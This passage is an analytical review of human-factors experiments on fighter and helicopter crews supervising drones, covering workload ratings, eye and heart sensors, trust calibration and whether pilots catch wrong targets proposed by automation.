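Some of what happened in the simulator supports the observers. Gunners occasionally left radio calls unanswered, let the helicopter's own sight drift as far as it would go, and asked for control of the drone's flight but were then too busy to take it. These lapses seem inconsistent with having enough capacity for all desirable additional tasks. The observers also came from Army offices responsible for the Apache, so any institutional bias would probably have lowered their ratings. However, observers can only infer effort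 from what they see, and a sequence of switches that looks frantic may be routine to an experienced gunner.

The pass also depends on averaging over missions and tasks. The observers' median rating for gunners was 5, so at least half of those ratings were at or above the preferred limit. Rating their own workload, the back-seat pilots gave evasive manoeuvres an average of 5 with the drone, compared with 2.9 across all tasks. One comment was that evading was too demanding to use the drone at the same time. A fighter pilot evading a missile could face the same problem if a CCA sent a request to fire at that moment.

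An F-22 pilot would also have a harder job because the Apache crew shared the work between two people, and their single drone served as an extra sensor and did not propose targets to attack.

Later Army tests used real aircraft. In spring 2012, Apache crews fought 28 mock battles in California, some with support from a Gray Eagle drone. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that the crews could reliably receive the drone's video but had some difficulty taking and keeping control of its sensor. In a further test, pilots said a newer version of the helicopter was easier to use and gave them less workload than its predecessor. Yet DOT&E found that teaming with drones had limited effectiveness in both versions, partly because linking the aircraft took exacting preparation. A lower workload rating is poor evidence that a team works, because a pilot whose drone fails to connect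 has one fewer aircraft to supervise.

### Ratings from memory

Ratings are easy to collect, and the same questionnaire works in a simulator, a helicopter or an F-22. Roscoe considered reports from experienced test pilots the most used and probably the most reliable way to assess workload in flight, but warned that bias and preconceived ideas can distort them. Researchers at Bedford therefore also recorded pilots' heart rates for more than fifteen years. Preconceptions could also have affected the 2025 experiment, because the pilots could tell from the names of the aircraft which kind of team they had.

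People also use rating scales differently. Suppose one pilot rates two missions 2 and 3, and another rates the same missions 5 and 6. Both found the second mission one point harder, and an experiment in which every pilot flies both missions will detect that difference. But if the limit is 5, both of the first pilot's ratings pass and one of the second pilot's fails, even though the cockpit is the same. The Army's pass mark is exposed to this problem in a way that the Air Force comparisons are not.

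If a pilot spends 90 minutes in the simulator and takes 30 seconds over each of six targets, the choices that matter most for command take up three minutes, or about 3% of the mission. The pilot might base the rating on the worst moment, the last few minutes or a general impression, and researchers can't tell which from the number. Rating tasks separately, as the Apache crews did, helps, but it still relies on memory.

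For these reasons, Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, recommend combining ratings with measures of performance and physiology. The 2025 experiment recorded the pilots' brain activity, but its first results cover only the questionnaire. Pilots' ratings of their own awareness need particular caution, because research reviewed by Roth and colleagues suggests that these ratings measure confidence better than actual awareness. Workload ratings have a firmer basis because people can feel effort, but they do not measure accuracy. In *Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters*, rated workload fell about equally with and without training, although the training reduced errors.

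One method Roth and colleagues describe would suit the four-aircraft simulator well. During the mission a prompt appears, and the pilot presses a key when ready to take a question. The delay indicates how busy the pilot is at that moment, and the answer shows whether the pilot is keeping up with events. With a mixed team, the question could be which aircraft still has a bomb.

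## Measuring where pilots look while software flies a dogfight

Eye and heart sensors avoid the delay of a questionnaire and the interruption of a question during the mission. The most relevant sensor experiments came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2019. ACE aimed to develop software that could fly a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, while the pilot managed the wider battle. I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that Air Force test pilots made many flights in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. Sensors in the cockpits gave researchers clues about whether the pilots trusted the software.

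### Software in the pilot's own jet

In these experiments, the software flew the aircraft the pilot was sitting in, but its control was partly simulated. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the AI generated control inputs and a safety pilot in the cockpit carried them out.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, put nine pilots through nine short combat scenarios in live flight. The pilots worked on a mission-management task while monitoring the autonomous agent that controlled their jet. The researchers derived three possible signs of trust: whether the pilot disengaged the autonomy, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's moment-to-moment workload. They compared these with the pilots' own reports of trust, but left it to later work to establish whether a given level of trust was appropriate,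 too high or too low.

The study had only nine pilots, who flew 81 fights in total if each flew every scenario. They were test pilots, whose job includes looking for faults, so they may have checked the software more than squadron pilots would. But they also knew that a safety pilot was aboard, which is a good reason to check less.

A pilot commanding CCA also has less time for other work when checking the software, and the same sensors can record how pilots divide their time. But the amount of checking measured in the L-29 probably doesn't carry over to CCA. A pilot in the L-29 feels every turn and can monitor the software partly without looking, while a pilot commanding a CCA 50 kilometres away can't feel it turn. The L-29 pilot could also die if the software makes a bad mistake, and can disengage it immediately. A pilot who distrusts a CCA can only send it another order, and the person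 in danger may be someone in another aircraft.

In 2024, according to Aerospace Testing International, the Iowa laboratory and Lockheed Martin flew a test much closer to a CCA mission. Software flew two L-29s against virtual opponents, while a battle manager in the back seat of a third jet assigned targets on a touchscreen, with orders such as "Hawk One engage adversary number two". The software then flew the attack and fired virtual missiles. The report contains no gaze, workload or trust data for the battle manager, who did not have to fly a jet while assigning targets.

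### Turning eyes and heartbeats into numbers

An eye tracker estimates the direction of a pilot's gaze, and a head tracker records where the helmet points. Software combines the two to work out which part of the cockpit the pilot is looking at. The University of Iowa laboratory's recording system time-stamps each reading, so researchers can match a glance with a heartbeat or a button press, according to the university's *CATS in a Nutshell* (2020). The laboratory also calculates how irregular the pilot's head movements are, as a sign of fatigue and focus. It does the same for movements of the flight controls, whose irregularity it says relates strongly to stress and overload. But when software is flying, the pilot isn't moving the controls, so researchers lose one of the more useful signals.

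Heart signals are harder to interpret. *Deterministically Nonlinear Dynamical Classification of Cognitive Workload* (Engler, Schnell and Walwanis, 2013) describes a method that uses the whole shape of the electrocardiogram, the heart's voltage as recorded by electrodes. The software takes three voltage readings at a time, spaced eight readings apart in the published example, and uses them as the coordinates of a point in space. As the heart beats, the point travels around a loop that never repeats exactly. The software lays a grid over the loop and counts how often the point moves from each cell to each other cell. The resulting table is a signature of that stretch of heartbeat. The software compares it with signatures from tasks that people have already rated on the Bedford scale, and reports the rating of the closest match. To keep the estimate current, it repeatedly replaces the oldest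 data with the newest and compares again.

Five people tested the method by doing cockpit-like computer tasks at four levels of difficulty on three days. Recordings from the first day supplied the reference signatures. The average Bedford workload ratings that day were 3.6, 3.8, 5.4 and 6.6 for the four levels. The method then identified the right level in 19 of 20 sessions on the second day and 18 of 20 on the third.

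Those scores are high, but the test was fairly easy. The same five people supplied the reference data and the test data, and each of them did the four levels in the same order every day. The software may therefore have been matching heart data from a known person at a known point in the session. It can also output only the average rating for a task in its reference data. One participant rated the hardest level only 4, but a correct match for that person produces 6.6.

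Hoke, Reuter and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual-Cognitive & Physiological Assessment of Training Effectiveness*, tested the heart-based method in the L-29 jet with ten inexperienced pilots. The pilots flew turns, climbs and descents, first on the ground with the jet serving as a simulator and then in the air. In half of the runs, they also had to track four of eight balls moving on a screen. The heart-based workload estimates were consistently higher than the pilots' own Bedford ratings. Hoke and colleagues suspect that the pilots misjudged their workload, because they could follow the balls only when these moved about 97% more slowly than at home. This argument is reasonable, but the heart-based method was calibrated against Bedford ratings, so a persistent disagreement with them is also evidence against the method.

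Neither experiment physically resembled a dogfight. The steepest turn Hoke and colleagues set was banked at 45 degrees, which makes a pilot feel about 1.4 times as heavy as normal if the jet holds its altitude. The L-29 can turn hard enough to make a pilot feel 8 times as heavy, which is enough by itself to affect the heart.

### One minute of readings

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an eye tracker takes 60 readings a second, or 600 in ten seconds. If 240 of them fall on the opponent, the flight instruments or the software's display, the pilot has spent 4 of the 10 seconds checking the software. The check ratio is the share of the last 30 seconds that the pilot spent checking. The workload column uses the four values available in the experiment by Engler and colleagues. The pilot receives two mission tasks in each ten-second block.

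| Seconds | Time checking the autonomy | Check ratio, last 30 seconds | Workload from the heart | Mission tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 4 s | – | 3.8 | 2 of 2 |
| 10–20 | 4 s | – | 3.8 | 2 of 2 |
| 20–30 | 4 s | 40% | 3.8 | 2 of 2 |
| 30–40 | 1 s | 30% | 3.8 | 2 of 2 |
| 40–50 | 1 s | 20% | 5.4 | 1 of 2 |
| 50–60 | 1 s | 10% | 6.6 | 0 of 2 |

A crude trust score would be 100% minus the check ratio, assuming that people don't watch what they trust. In the second half of this minute, the score rises from 60% to 90%, but the workload estimate also nearly doubles and the pilot stops completing tasks. A more likely explanation than growing trust is that the pilot is stuck on a problem and has stopped checking everything else.

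The example also shows that averaging delays the measurement. The pilot's checking dropped at second 30, but the ratio does not show the full drop until second 60. A shorter window would show it sooner, but a single long glance at the radio would then look like a change in trust.

### Trust, overload or neglect

Experiments on other tasks give good reason to doubt that fewer glances mean more trust. In *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, Sato (2020) describes earlier research in which people did a tracking task while automation handled a monitoring task. When the tracking got harder, they looked at the automation less and trusted it less. Sato's explanation is that people who look less have a poorer idea of what the automation is doing.

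In research at USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, Army aviators complied with automation more when their workload was higher, and their stated trust was not enough to predict how they used it. This suggests that lower trust may not make an overloaded pilot more cautious. These were different people doing different tasks, so combining the results is risky. But if both results hold in a cockpit, a busy pilot may look at the software less, trust it less and still do what it recommends. That pilot would score well on a trust measure based on glances but would not have substantive command. The gap between stated trust and behaviour is also a problem for Highland and colleagues, who used pilots' stated trust to validate their sensor measures.

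Instructions affect gaze too. Hoke and colleagues asked their pilots to develop a regular scan between the ball task and the flight instruments. As the flying got harder, the pilots' workload ratings rose, but the share of time they spent looking at each display did not change significantly. If an air force trains pilots to glance at each CCA every ten seconds, the number of glances will mostly show how well they follow their training.

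This table sets out what one would expect to see if a pilot starts looking at the software less:

| Why the pilot looks less | Workload estimate | Mission tasks | If the software makes a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software has earned trust | Steady or lower | Steady or better | Pilot notices in time to act |
| The pilot is overloaded | Higher | Worse | Pilot notices late or not at all |
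| The pilot is neglecting the software | Steady or lower | Steady or better | Pilot notices late or not at all |

When they work, heart signals and task scores can identify an overloaded pilot, but they can't distinguish earned trust from neglect. That again requires deliberate errors. The L-29 setup suits this well because the safety pilot could occasionally fly a poor but safe turn, and the researchers could time how long the pilot being studied took to object. The published summaries of the Iowa studies don't mention any deliberate errors.

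Disengagements, when a pilot switches the software off, are stronger evidence than glances, but they are scarce. DARPA considered borrowing a measure from self-driving cars, miles per disengagement, according to *Automating Flight Control*. In the programme's later dogfights over California, software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard who could disengage it. Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to, so those flights provide no data on how quickly the pilots would have reacted to a failure.

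Testers also need to know how good the software is. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, borrows a definition of over-trust and under-trust that uses three probabilities: the software's chance of success at a task, the pilot's estimate of that chance, and the pilot's own chance of success by hand. Over-trust means that the pilot thinks the software is better when the pilot is better, and under-trust is the reverse. Suppose a pilot would win a given fight 60% of the time and thinks the software would win 75% of the time. If the software would really win 50%, the pilot is over-trusting it and should take over. If it would really win 65%, the pilot's estimate is still too high, but the definition doesn't count this as over-trust because leaving the software in control is the right choice.

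The definition fits a cockpit where either the pilot or the software can fly much better than it fits a CCA. A pilot commanding a CCA usually has to decide whether to look again before consenting to a shot. Even if the software identifies targets better than the pilot, the pilot may catch some of its errors by looking again. An adequate test for CCA would measure whether the pilot checks often enough, given how often the software is wrong and how much harm an error would do.

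### Cues that direct attention

People who trust a machine too much leave it alone for too long, and those who trust it too little supervise it at the expense of other tasks, according to the University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams*. An attention-calibration system tries to correct both errors. It needs a measure of how closely the pilot is watching the software, an estimate of how much watching the software needs at that moment, and a cue to shift the pilot's attention between the software and other tasks.

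Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a calibration system in live combat manoeuvres. ACE partly funded the work. The autonomous agents' control of the aircraft was simulated. Participants did combat tasks other than flying, with and without the system, while the researchers measured their gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, performance and trust rose and workload fell. The abstract does not give the size of these effects or the number of participants, and it does not describe the system's cues.

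The rise in performance makes the lower workload more convincing, because pilots who had dropped some of their combat tasks should have scored worse. The pilots might still have saved effort by checking the autonomy less, and the abstract doesn't report which way gaze shifted. The rise in trust is harder to judge. It was an improvement if the pilots had been too suspicious, but a reassuring display could also raise trust in unreliable software. A test with simulated autonomy, presumably with a competent human at the controls, is unlikely to expose that problem.

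SoarTech led the first phase of ACE's work on measuring trust, with the Iowa laboratory among its partners, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021). Taylor, who worked on an earlier design for the programme at SoarTech, describes three cues that appeared in the pilot's helmet display in virtual reality. One showed whether the software rated its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. Another gave the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, such as 75%, as estimated by a separate assessor. The third warned of hard turns a few seconds ahead.

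Pilots found the offensive-or-defensive cue useful, though some wanted it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. That preference makes sense because a constant cue gives pilots one more thing to watch. The chance of winning was difficult to calculate, and showing it would be useful only if the estimate were reliable. The software's assessment also changed several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display enough for people to read it.

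Taylor points out that calibration must sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the software, which a manufacturer may be reluctant to build in. Taylor also notes that different autonomy packages don't supply equivalent data about themselves. An air force can change a CCA's mission autonomy between flights or even during one, so a "75%" from one supplier's software might not mean the same as a "75%" from another's.

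According to I-Connect007, the programme's later work on trust included a simulator event in January 2023 and plans for trust flights in the X-62A. Have Fortitude, another Test Pilot School project on trust, used Iowa's L-29s, according to DVIDS. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, set out to find which factors in a fight, such as the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the information on the displays, affect the workload of a pilot who isn't flying. A calibration system would need this kind of result because it should give cues when the pilot has the capacity to respond.

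### Lost signals in a Rafale simulator

All of these estimates depend on sensors that keep working while a pilot moves, sweats and looks around. An experiment in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* shows how much data can be lost even in a simulator. Five French Navy pilots flew demanding training missions in a realistic Rafale fighter simulator as part of qualifying for a higher grade. They wore a chest belt that recorded heart and breathing signals and a wristband that measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Two linked eye trackers recorded the size of their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort.

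The team ran 22 missions, five of them to test the equipment. It then rejected all the data from two of the five pilots because the signals were poor or could not be synchronised with the rest. That left nine missions by three pilots, about half of the 17 meant for analysis. The team also dropped skin conductance for everyone because the signal was too noisy, probably from arm movements. *Innovative multi-sensors device deployment for fighter pilots activity study*, which describes the equipment, still reports high-quality measures overall. That may be fair, since the sensors that worked seem to have worked well. Sensor loss also affected an F-16 simulator study of whether aircrew catch drones' targeting errors.

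To clean the remaining signals, the researchers removed impossible values, filtered out the pupil's response to light and rescaled each pilot's readings to remove differences between people. They then averaged the readings over each radio exchange, plus five seconds on either side. The results mostly made sense. Heart rate and pupil size were jointly highest in combat tasks such as engaging a target or defending the aircraft. But landing appeared to be low workload because the pupils were small, although earlier studies of pilots had found signs of higher workload during landing. Landing may be easy for a Navy pilot in a simulator, or the filter may not have removed all the effects of light.

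Averaging also hides short events here, since a three-second exchange that includes a decision to fire makes up only 23% of the 13 seconds averaged. Rescaling with readings from the whole session is also a problem for live monitoring, because those readings aren't complete until the session ends. A system in a cockpit would have to rely on the pilot's earlier flights, and the same pilot may be tired, hot or caffeinated on a different day.

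Lost eye-tracking data can also bias a trust estimate. A pilot in a dogfight often looks over one shoulder to keep the opponent in sight, which is when a cockpit camera is most likely to lose track of the eyes. In the invented example, the pilot spent 240 of 600 readings, or 40%, checking the autonomy. If the tracker loses 180 of those 240 because the pilot has turned to watch the opponent, only 60 of the remaining 420 readings are checks, and the check ratio falls to 14%. The pilot would seem to trust the software much more while watching it just as closely. A head tracker would help because it would at least show which way the pilot had turned.

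A reading that indicates overload in one pilot may be normal for another. D'Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues measured brain activity and heart rhythm in simulated helicopter flights and found that the signals were consistent within each person but varied substantially between people, so they recommend a profile for each pilot. Engler and colleagues had hoped to avoid individual profiles by building a model from a group's data, but they tested it only on those same people. An air force that wanted to monitor its CCA pilots this way would probably have to record each one under known workloads first, then repeat the recordings often enough to notice changes in the pilot's normal readings.

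## Whether aircrew catch wrong targets proposed by drones

Eye trackers and heart monitors can show that a pilot is busy, but researchers have to propose wrong targets to find out whether the pilot would catch them. Two recent experiments did this. In one, French aircrew judged drones' proposals, half of which were wrong. In the other, people in an F-16 simulator received confidence scores that sometimes wrongly indicated that decoys were real targets.

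### Ten proposals on a low-level flight

*Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters* reports the experiment at the French Air and Space Force academy. Forty military aircrew, aged about 24 on average, wore virtual-reality headsets and flew a simulated fighter for 15 minutes, following the terrain at low altitude. Ten times per flight, about every 90 seconds, a sound and a yellow flash announced a proposal from a drone. A cockpit display showed a target and a reference object, with a short statement about where one lay relative to the other. Participants had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct, and received no feedback on their answers during the flight.

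After the first flight, 18 of the 40 spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer judging another 160 proposals. This time, a screen after each answer showed the correct answer and a compass lined up with the picture. The other 22 were told not to practise. Everyone flew again 24 hours later.

| | Trained group, first flight | Trained group, second flight | Untrained group, first flight | Untrained group, second flight |
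|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Average response time | 7.5 s | 6.0 s | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |
| Rated workload | 14.0 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 13.2 |

On the first flight, both groups did about as well as they would have by guessing. The differences between individuals also look like the result of guessing. If people guess at ten proposals each, their error rates will have a standard deviation of about 0.16, and the actual figures were 0.15 and 0.17. So there is no sign that a few people were skilled while the rest guessed. But the participants do not seem to have answered carelessly, since they used most of the ten seconds.

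The averages were so close to the limit that some people probably ran out of time, and the published method does not include a rule for scoring missing answers. If they counted as errors, someone who left two of ten proposals unanswered and misjudged three others would have an error rate of 0.5, despite getting five of eight answers right. The distinction between missing and wrong answers would also matter in combat, because a drone that needs consent does not fire when the pilot runs out of time.

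Training nearly halved the error rate and made answers faster, so the trained aircrew did not gain accuracy by taking longer. The untrained group's error rate also fell, but chance could explain the drop (p = 0.06).

The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of repetition, because the trained group practised the same puzzle it later faced in the air, while the other group did nothing in between. The feedback screen also included a compass. If much of the difficulty lay in working out which way the picture faced, simply adding a compass to the cockpit display might have helped as much as 45 minutes of practice, but the team did not test this.

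The workload ratings came from a shortened NASA-TLX with scales for mental demand, time pressure, performance and effort. The team had expected workload to fall more in the trained group, but the drops in the two groups (1.5 and 1.2 points) did not differ significantly. An air force that had only the questionnaires would conclude that both groups were coping equally well, even though one was still getting 43% of its answers wrong.

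This is understandable because, on the first flight, ten answers of 7.5 seconds took up 75 seconds of a 15-minute flight, a utilisation of about 8%. Most of what people rated was therefore low flying, and they had no feedback on their errors. The published results do not include how well anyone flew. This omission matters because a jet at 200 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in 7.5 seconds, and some people may have answered better by neglecting the ground ahead.

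### Four wrong targets among twenty

The error rate in the French results counts both wrong proposals that aircrew approved and sound ones that they rejected. Only the first kind of error puts a weapon on the wrong target. The results do not separate the two, so estimating the share of wrong proposals that aircrew caught requires an assumption about how the errors were split.

Suppose a drone makes 20 proposals, four of them wrong, and the pilot's errors fall evenly on right and wrong proposals. At an error rate of 0.5, the pilot rejects eight of the 16 right proposals and accepts two of the four wrong ones. At 0.25, the pilot rejects four right proposals and accepts one wrong one.

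| | Wrong proposals caught | Wrong proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Sound proposals rejected | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot approves everything | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 20% |
| Error rate 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 20% |
| Error rate 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 7.7% |

The pilot with an error rate of 0.5 catches 50% of wrong targets, but one in five approved targets is still wrong, the same share as if the pilot had approved everything. The check halves the number of attacks without making any of them more likely to be right, and switching the drone off at random half the time would have the same effect. At an error rate of 0.25, the check does improve the selection, although one wrong target still gets through and the pilot rejects four good ones.

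The assumption of even errors could easily be false. Because half of the proposals in the French flights were wrong, the overall error rate is the average of the rates at which pilots approve wrong proposals and reject sound ones. An error rate of 0.25 could come from a pilot who approves every sound proposal and half of the wrong ones, or from one who rejects every wrong proposal and half of the sound ones. Given the 20 proposals in the example, the first pilot would approve 18 targets, two of them wrong, and the second would approve eight, all of them right. The trained group's average catch rate could therefore lie anywhere between 50% and 100%. The team could narrow this down by publishing the two error rates separately, using data it must already have.

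The share of wrong proposals is also artificial, because nobody would buy a drone that was wrong half the time. When errors are rarer, a pilot with the same skill rejects more sound proposals for each wrong one caught. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, a pilot with an error rate of 0.25 rejects about 25 sound proposals and has a 75% chance of catching the wrong one, so about 33 good targets are lost for each wrong one caught. A commander would notice the lost targets long before noticing the benefit, and might well tell the pilot to trust the drone.

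People may also check less when errors are rare. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for drones, tests in which half the proposals are wrong will tend to overstate how many errors pilots would catch in service.

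### From a spatial puzzle to a decision to fire

Participants in the French task only had to decide whether a statement about position matched a picture, not whether the object was a tank or a lorry, whether it was hostile, or whether civilians were nearby. Identifying real targets might be harder because it involves more kinds of evidence, or easier because a pilot who knows the area would notice that something was out of place. The proposals also arrived one at a time, whereas several aircraft could send them together.

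The participants were young, and experienced pilots might not need such training. The same team had already tested older aircrew on a related task. Hurault, Froger and colleagues (2025), in *Optimisation cognitive de la prise de décision dans les systèmes fortement automatisés*, recruited 70 people from French fighter squadrons. The 39 experts averaged about 1,180 hours in fighters and the 31 intermediates about 97. Each read a short briefing that gave the type of target, a landmark, their relative positions and the attack heading. They then watched a ten-second video of a dive towards a target and chose whether to shoot. They were supposed to shoot only if all four details matched the briefing.

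The results suggest that the task draws on expertise, and the intermediates improved significantly after 45 minutes of training. This makes it less likely that the later result depended on using beginners. However, the experts did not take the training, so nobody knows whether it would help them. All participants sat at a laptop with no aircraft to fly, and Hurault and colleagues write that future research must confirm whether the improvement carries over to operations.

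To design the task, the team had asked 16 experienced aircrew for accounts of critical incidents on operations. The decision to fire came up in 34 of the 40 accounts, and in 28 of those the crew held fire. People asked for critical incidents will choose difficult ones, so these proportions are not typical of air operations. They do suggest that deciding not to fire is an ordinary part of the job and happens under strain, since 23 of the accounts described marked mental overload. Aircrew would receive a drone's proposals under the same strain.

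### Misleading scores in an F-16 simulator

The second experiment looks more like the job planned for CCA pilots. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 14 military pilots and 14 novices in a high-fidelity F-16 simulator with a tablet for commanding four CCA. Both researchers work for the simulator company CAE, which paid for the study. Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against enemy air defences. In each mission the CCA found five possible targets, some of which were decoys.

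The CCA combined their sensor readings into a confidence score from 0 to 100% for each possible target. Under the rules of engagement, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. Some scores were misleading and could make a decoy look like a target or the reverse. After each decision, participants received a report on whether it had been right.

One mission had five good scores and another had five bad ones. Of the other two, one had three bad scores followed by two good ones, and the other had three good scores followed by two bad ones. (A table in the paper gives a different schedule for two of the missions, but the results make sense only with the schedule described here.) Half of the 20 scores were therefore wrong, the same artificially high proportion as in the French flights.

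Participants followed the recommendations less in the missions where these were bad or began badly. Differences between missions accounted for more than half of the variation in compliance (partial η² = 0.58), which is a large effect. This is encouraging because it means people did not simply obey the tablet. But they also identified fewer of the targets correctly in those missions, so their scepticism did not make up for the bad advice. They must have accepted some misleading scores or rejected good ones after being misled earlier, and probably did both. Scielzo and Lin do not report the two errors separately, so this experiment provides no catch rate either. They also do not compare the pilots' accuracy with the novices', which would have shown whether flying experience helps.

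The reports after each decision made the test easier than combat in one respect. A participant who attacked a decoy found out at once and could be more suspicious of the next score, whereas a real pilot may not learn for hours what a missile hit.

### First impressions of a drone

During the missions, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 3.82 in the missions that were good or began well, and 2.37 in the others. Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy at the start of a mission set the level of trust, and that later changes in accuracy made no significant difference. Trust seemed to reset with each new mission.

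If so, a pilot who sees a drone get its first three targets right could go on to trust its fourth and fifth, which are wrong. But these missions can't fully separate the effect of first impressions from the effect of the number of good scores, because the mission that began well had three good scores out of five and the one that began badly had two. A person who updated sensibly after every score would also report more trust, averaged over the mission, in the one that began well.

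An earlier CAE experiment provides cleaner evidence. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) describes 28 people directing search-and-rescue drones after a simulated tornado. The system suggested flight paths, alternating between good and poor ones every three minutes. Each mission had equal periods of both, and only the order differed. Participants rejected an average of 2.68 good suggestions in missions that opened with poor advice, against 2.05 in missions that opened with good advice. First impressions seem to last, though here they mainly led people to reject good advice. The suggestions were routes, and participants could usually see on the map when one was poor.

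The workload results from the F-16 simulator were weak. In two of the missions, fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to steer around them, which was meant to make the work harder. Higher NASA-TLX scores went with lower accuracy in only one of the four missions, and Scielzo and Lin suspect that the boats were not demanding enough. In that one mission, people who reported more workload also followed fewer recommendations, contrary to the usual fear that overloaded pilots approve everything. But the mission opened with three bad scores, so a struggling participant may already have stopped relying on the system. A single correlation among 28 people is weak evidence either way.

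The sensors contributed little evidence. Participants wore a wristband to record heart and skin signals, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with its wireless link, and the experimenters mistakenly collected data only from the pilots. Only the heart data were usable. They showed a statistically significant change around the moments when pilots learned whether a decision had been right, but the change was tiny beside the normal variation (a difference of 0.02 against a standard deviation of 0.28 on the logarithmic scale used) and does not show who checked the scores.

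### Evidence to check against

The tablet also let participants open the readings from each CCA's sensors and check the combined score against them. This may be the most important feature of the experiment, because a person who sees only "87%" has no basis for disagreeing with it. Scielzo and Lin do not report how often people opened the readings, or whether those who did caught more errors. In the rescue experiment, participants read 81% of the sets of suggestions before deciding, but they had a minute to respond, and Hartzler and colleagues attribute the frequent checking to a fairly low workload.

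Two experiments with other groups suggest how much it matters to have something to check. In Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 135 people acted as drone operators. They saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as enemy or civilian for about two-thirds of a second. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people changed their answer 58% of the time, and accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

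Kahn and colleagues gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point a task with answers that were easier to check. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly, and then received advice supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst. The main analysis covers rounds in which the picture showed enough to determine the answer. Wrong advice from the algorithm led cadets to switch to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for members of the public of similar age and education.

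The 8.3% figure doesn't imply a catch rate of 91.7%, because a cadet who had already made the same mistake had no need to switch. The results also don't prove that military education made the difference, since the cadets were much better at the task from the start and the public took the test three years earlier. Visible evidence is one plausible explanation for the contrast with the robot experiment. People who could look at the aircraft again mostly kept to what they saw, while those in the robot experiment had only a fading memory to rely on and often deferred to a machine that had no relevant information. However, the tasks and participants differed in other ways too.

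In both experiments, people also committed to an answer before hearing the advice, whereas a CCA pilot will usually see the proposal first. Asking pilots for their own judgement before showing them the proposal might protect that judgement, but it would take time, as the criticism did in Dudek's simulator study. Raw sensor data come from the same aircraft as the combined score, so a decoy that fools every sensor will pass both checks.

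### Whether explanations help

A drone could also explain the reasoning behind its proposals. This might help the pilot spot a flaw, but the pilot may not have time to read the explanation.

A study of small search drones that predates CCA flights supports this worry. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed videos of four drones on a search to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. When two drones reacted to events at the same time, 64% of the online workers understood both reactions if each drone had only a brief label beside it, compared with 48% if the explanations were detailed. The most common complaint across the videos was that things happened too fast.

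Each worker watched one of five videos, so a handful of people may account for the gap between 64% and 48%. The median workload rating was similar with the brief labels (86) and the detailed explanations (84.5), so the ratings did not indicate that one group understood less.

In another video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it, and five of the seven experts accepted the mistake. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment can't show this, because every video contained an explanation, and people might have believed the drone just as readily without one.

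In a better-controlled test, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with an adviser that was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the display also showed how the adviser had reached its answer. When the adviser was wrong, it had missed or miscalculated a factor such as the effect of rain on fuel use. Students who were shown the explanation could find the mistake by comparing the explanation with the map.

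| | Basic display | Display with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | about 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Rated workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The explanations reduced workload and made people faster and more accurate overall. Nearly all the improvement came from accepting good advice, and the rate at which people caught bad advice hardly changed. An air force that tested such a display by workload, speed and total accuracy would judge it a success on all three measures, even though about as many wrong targets would get through as before.

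Some of the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate, but people rejected only 64% of the wrong advice labelled "highly" confident, compared with 74% of the wrong advice labelled "somewhat" confident. Relying more on confident advice is reasonable, and across all missions the labels neither helped nor harmed. But this reliance is harmful in the rare cases when the machine is both confident and wrong, as it would be if it gave a decoy a 95% score on a CCA pilot's tablet.

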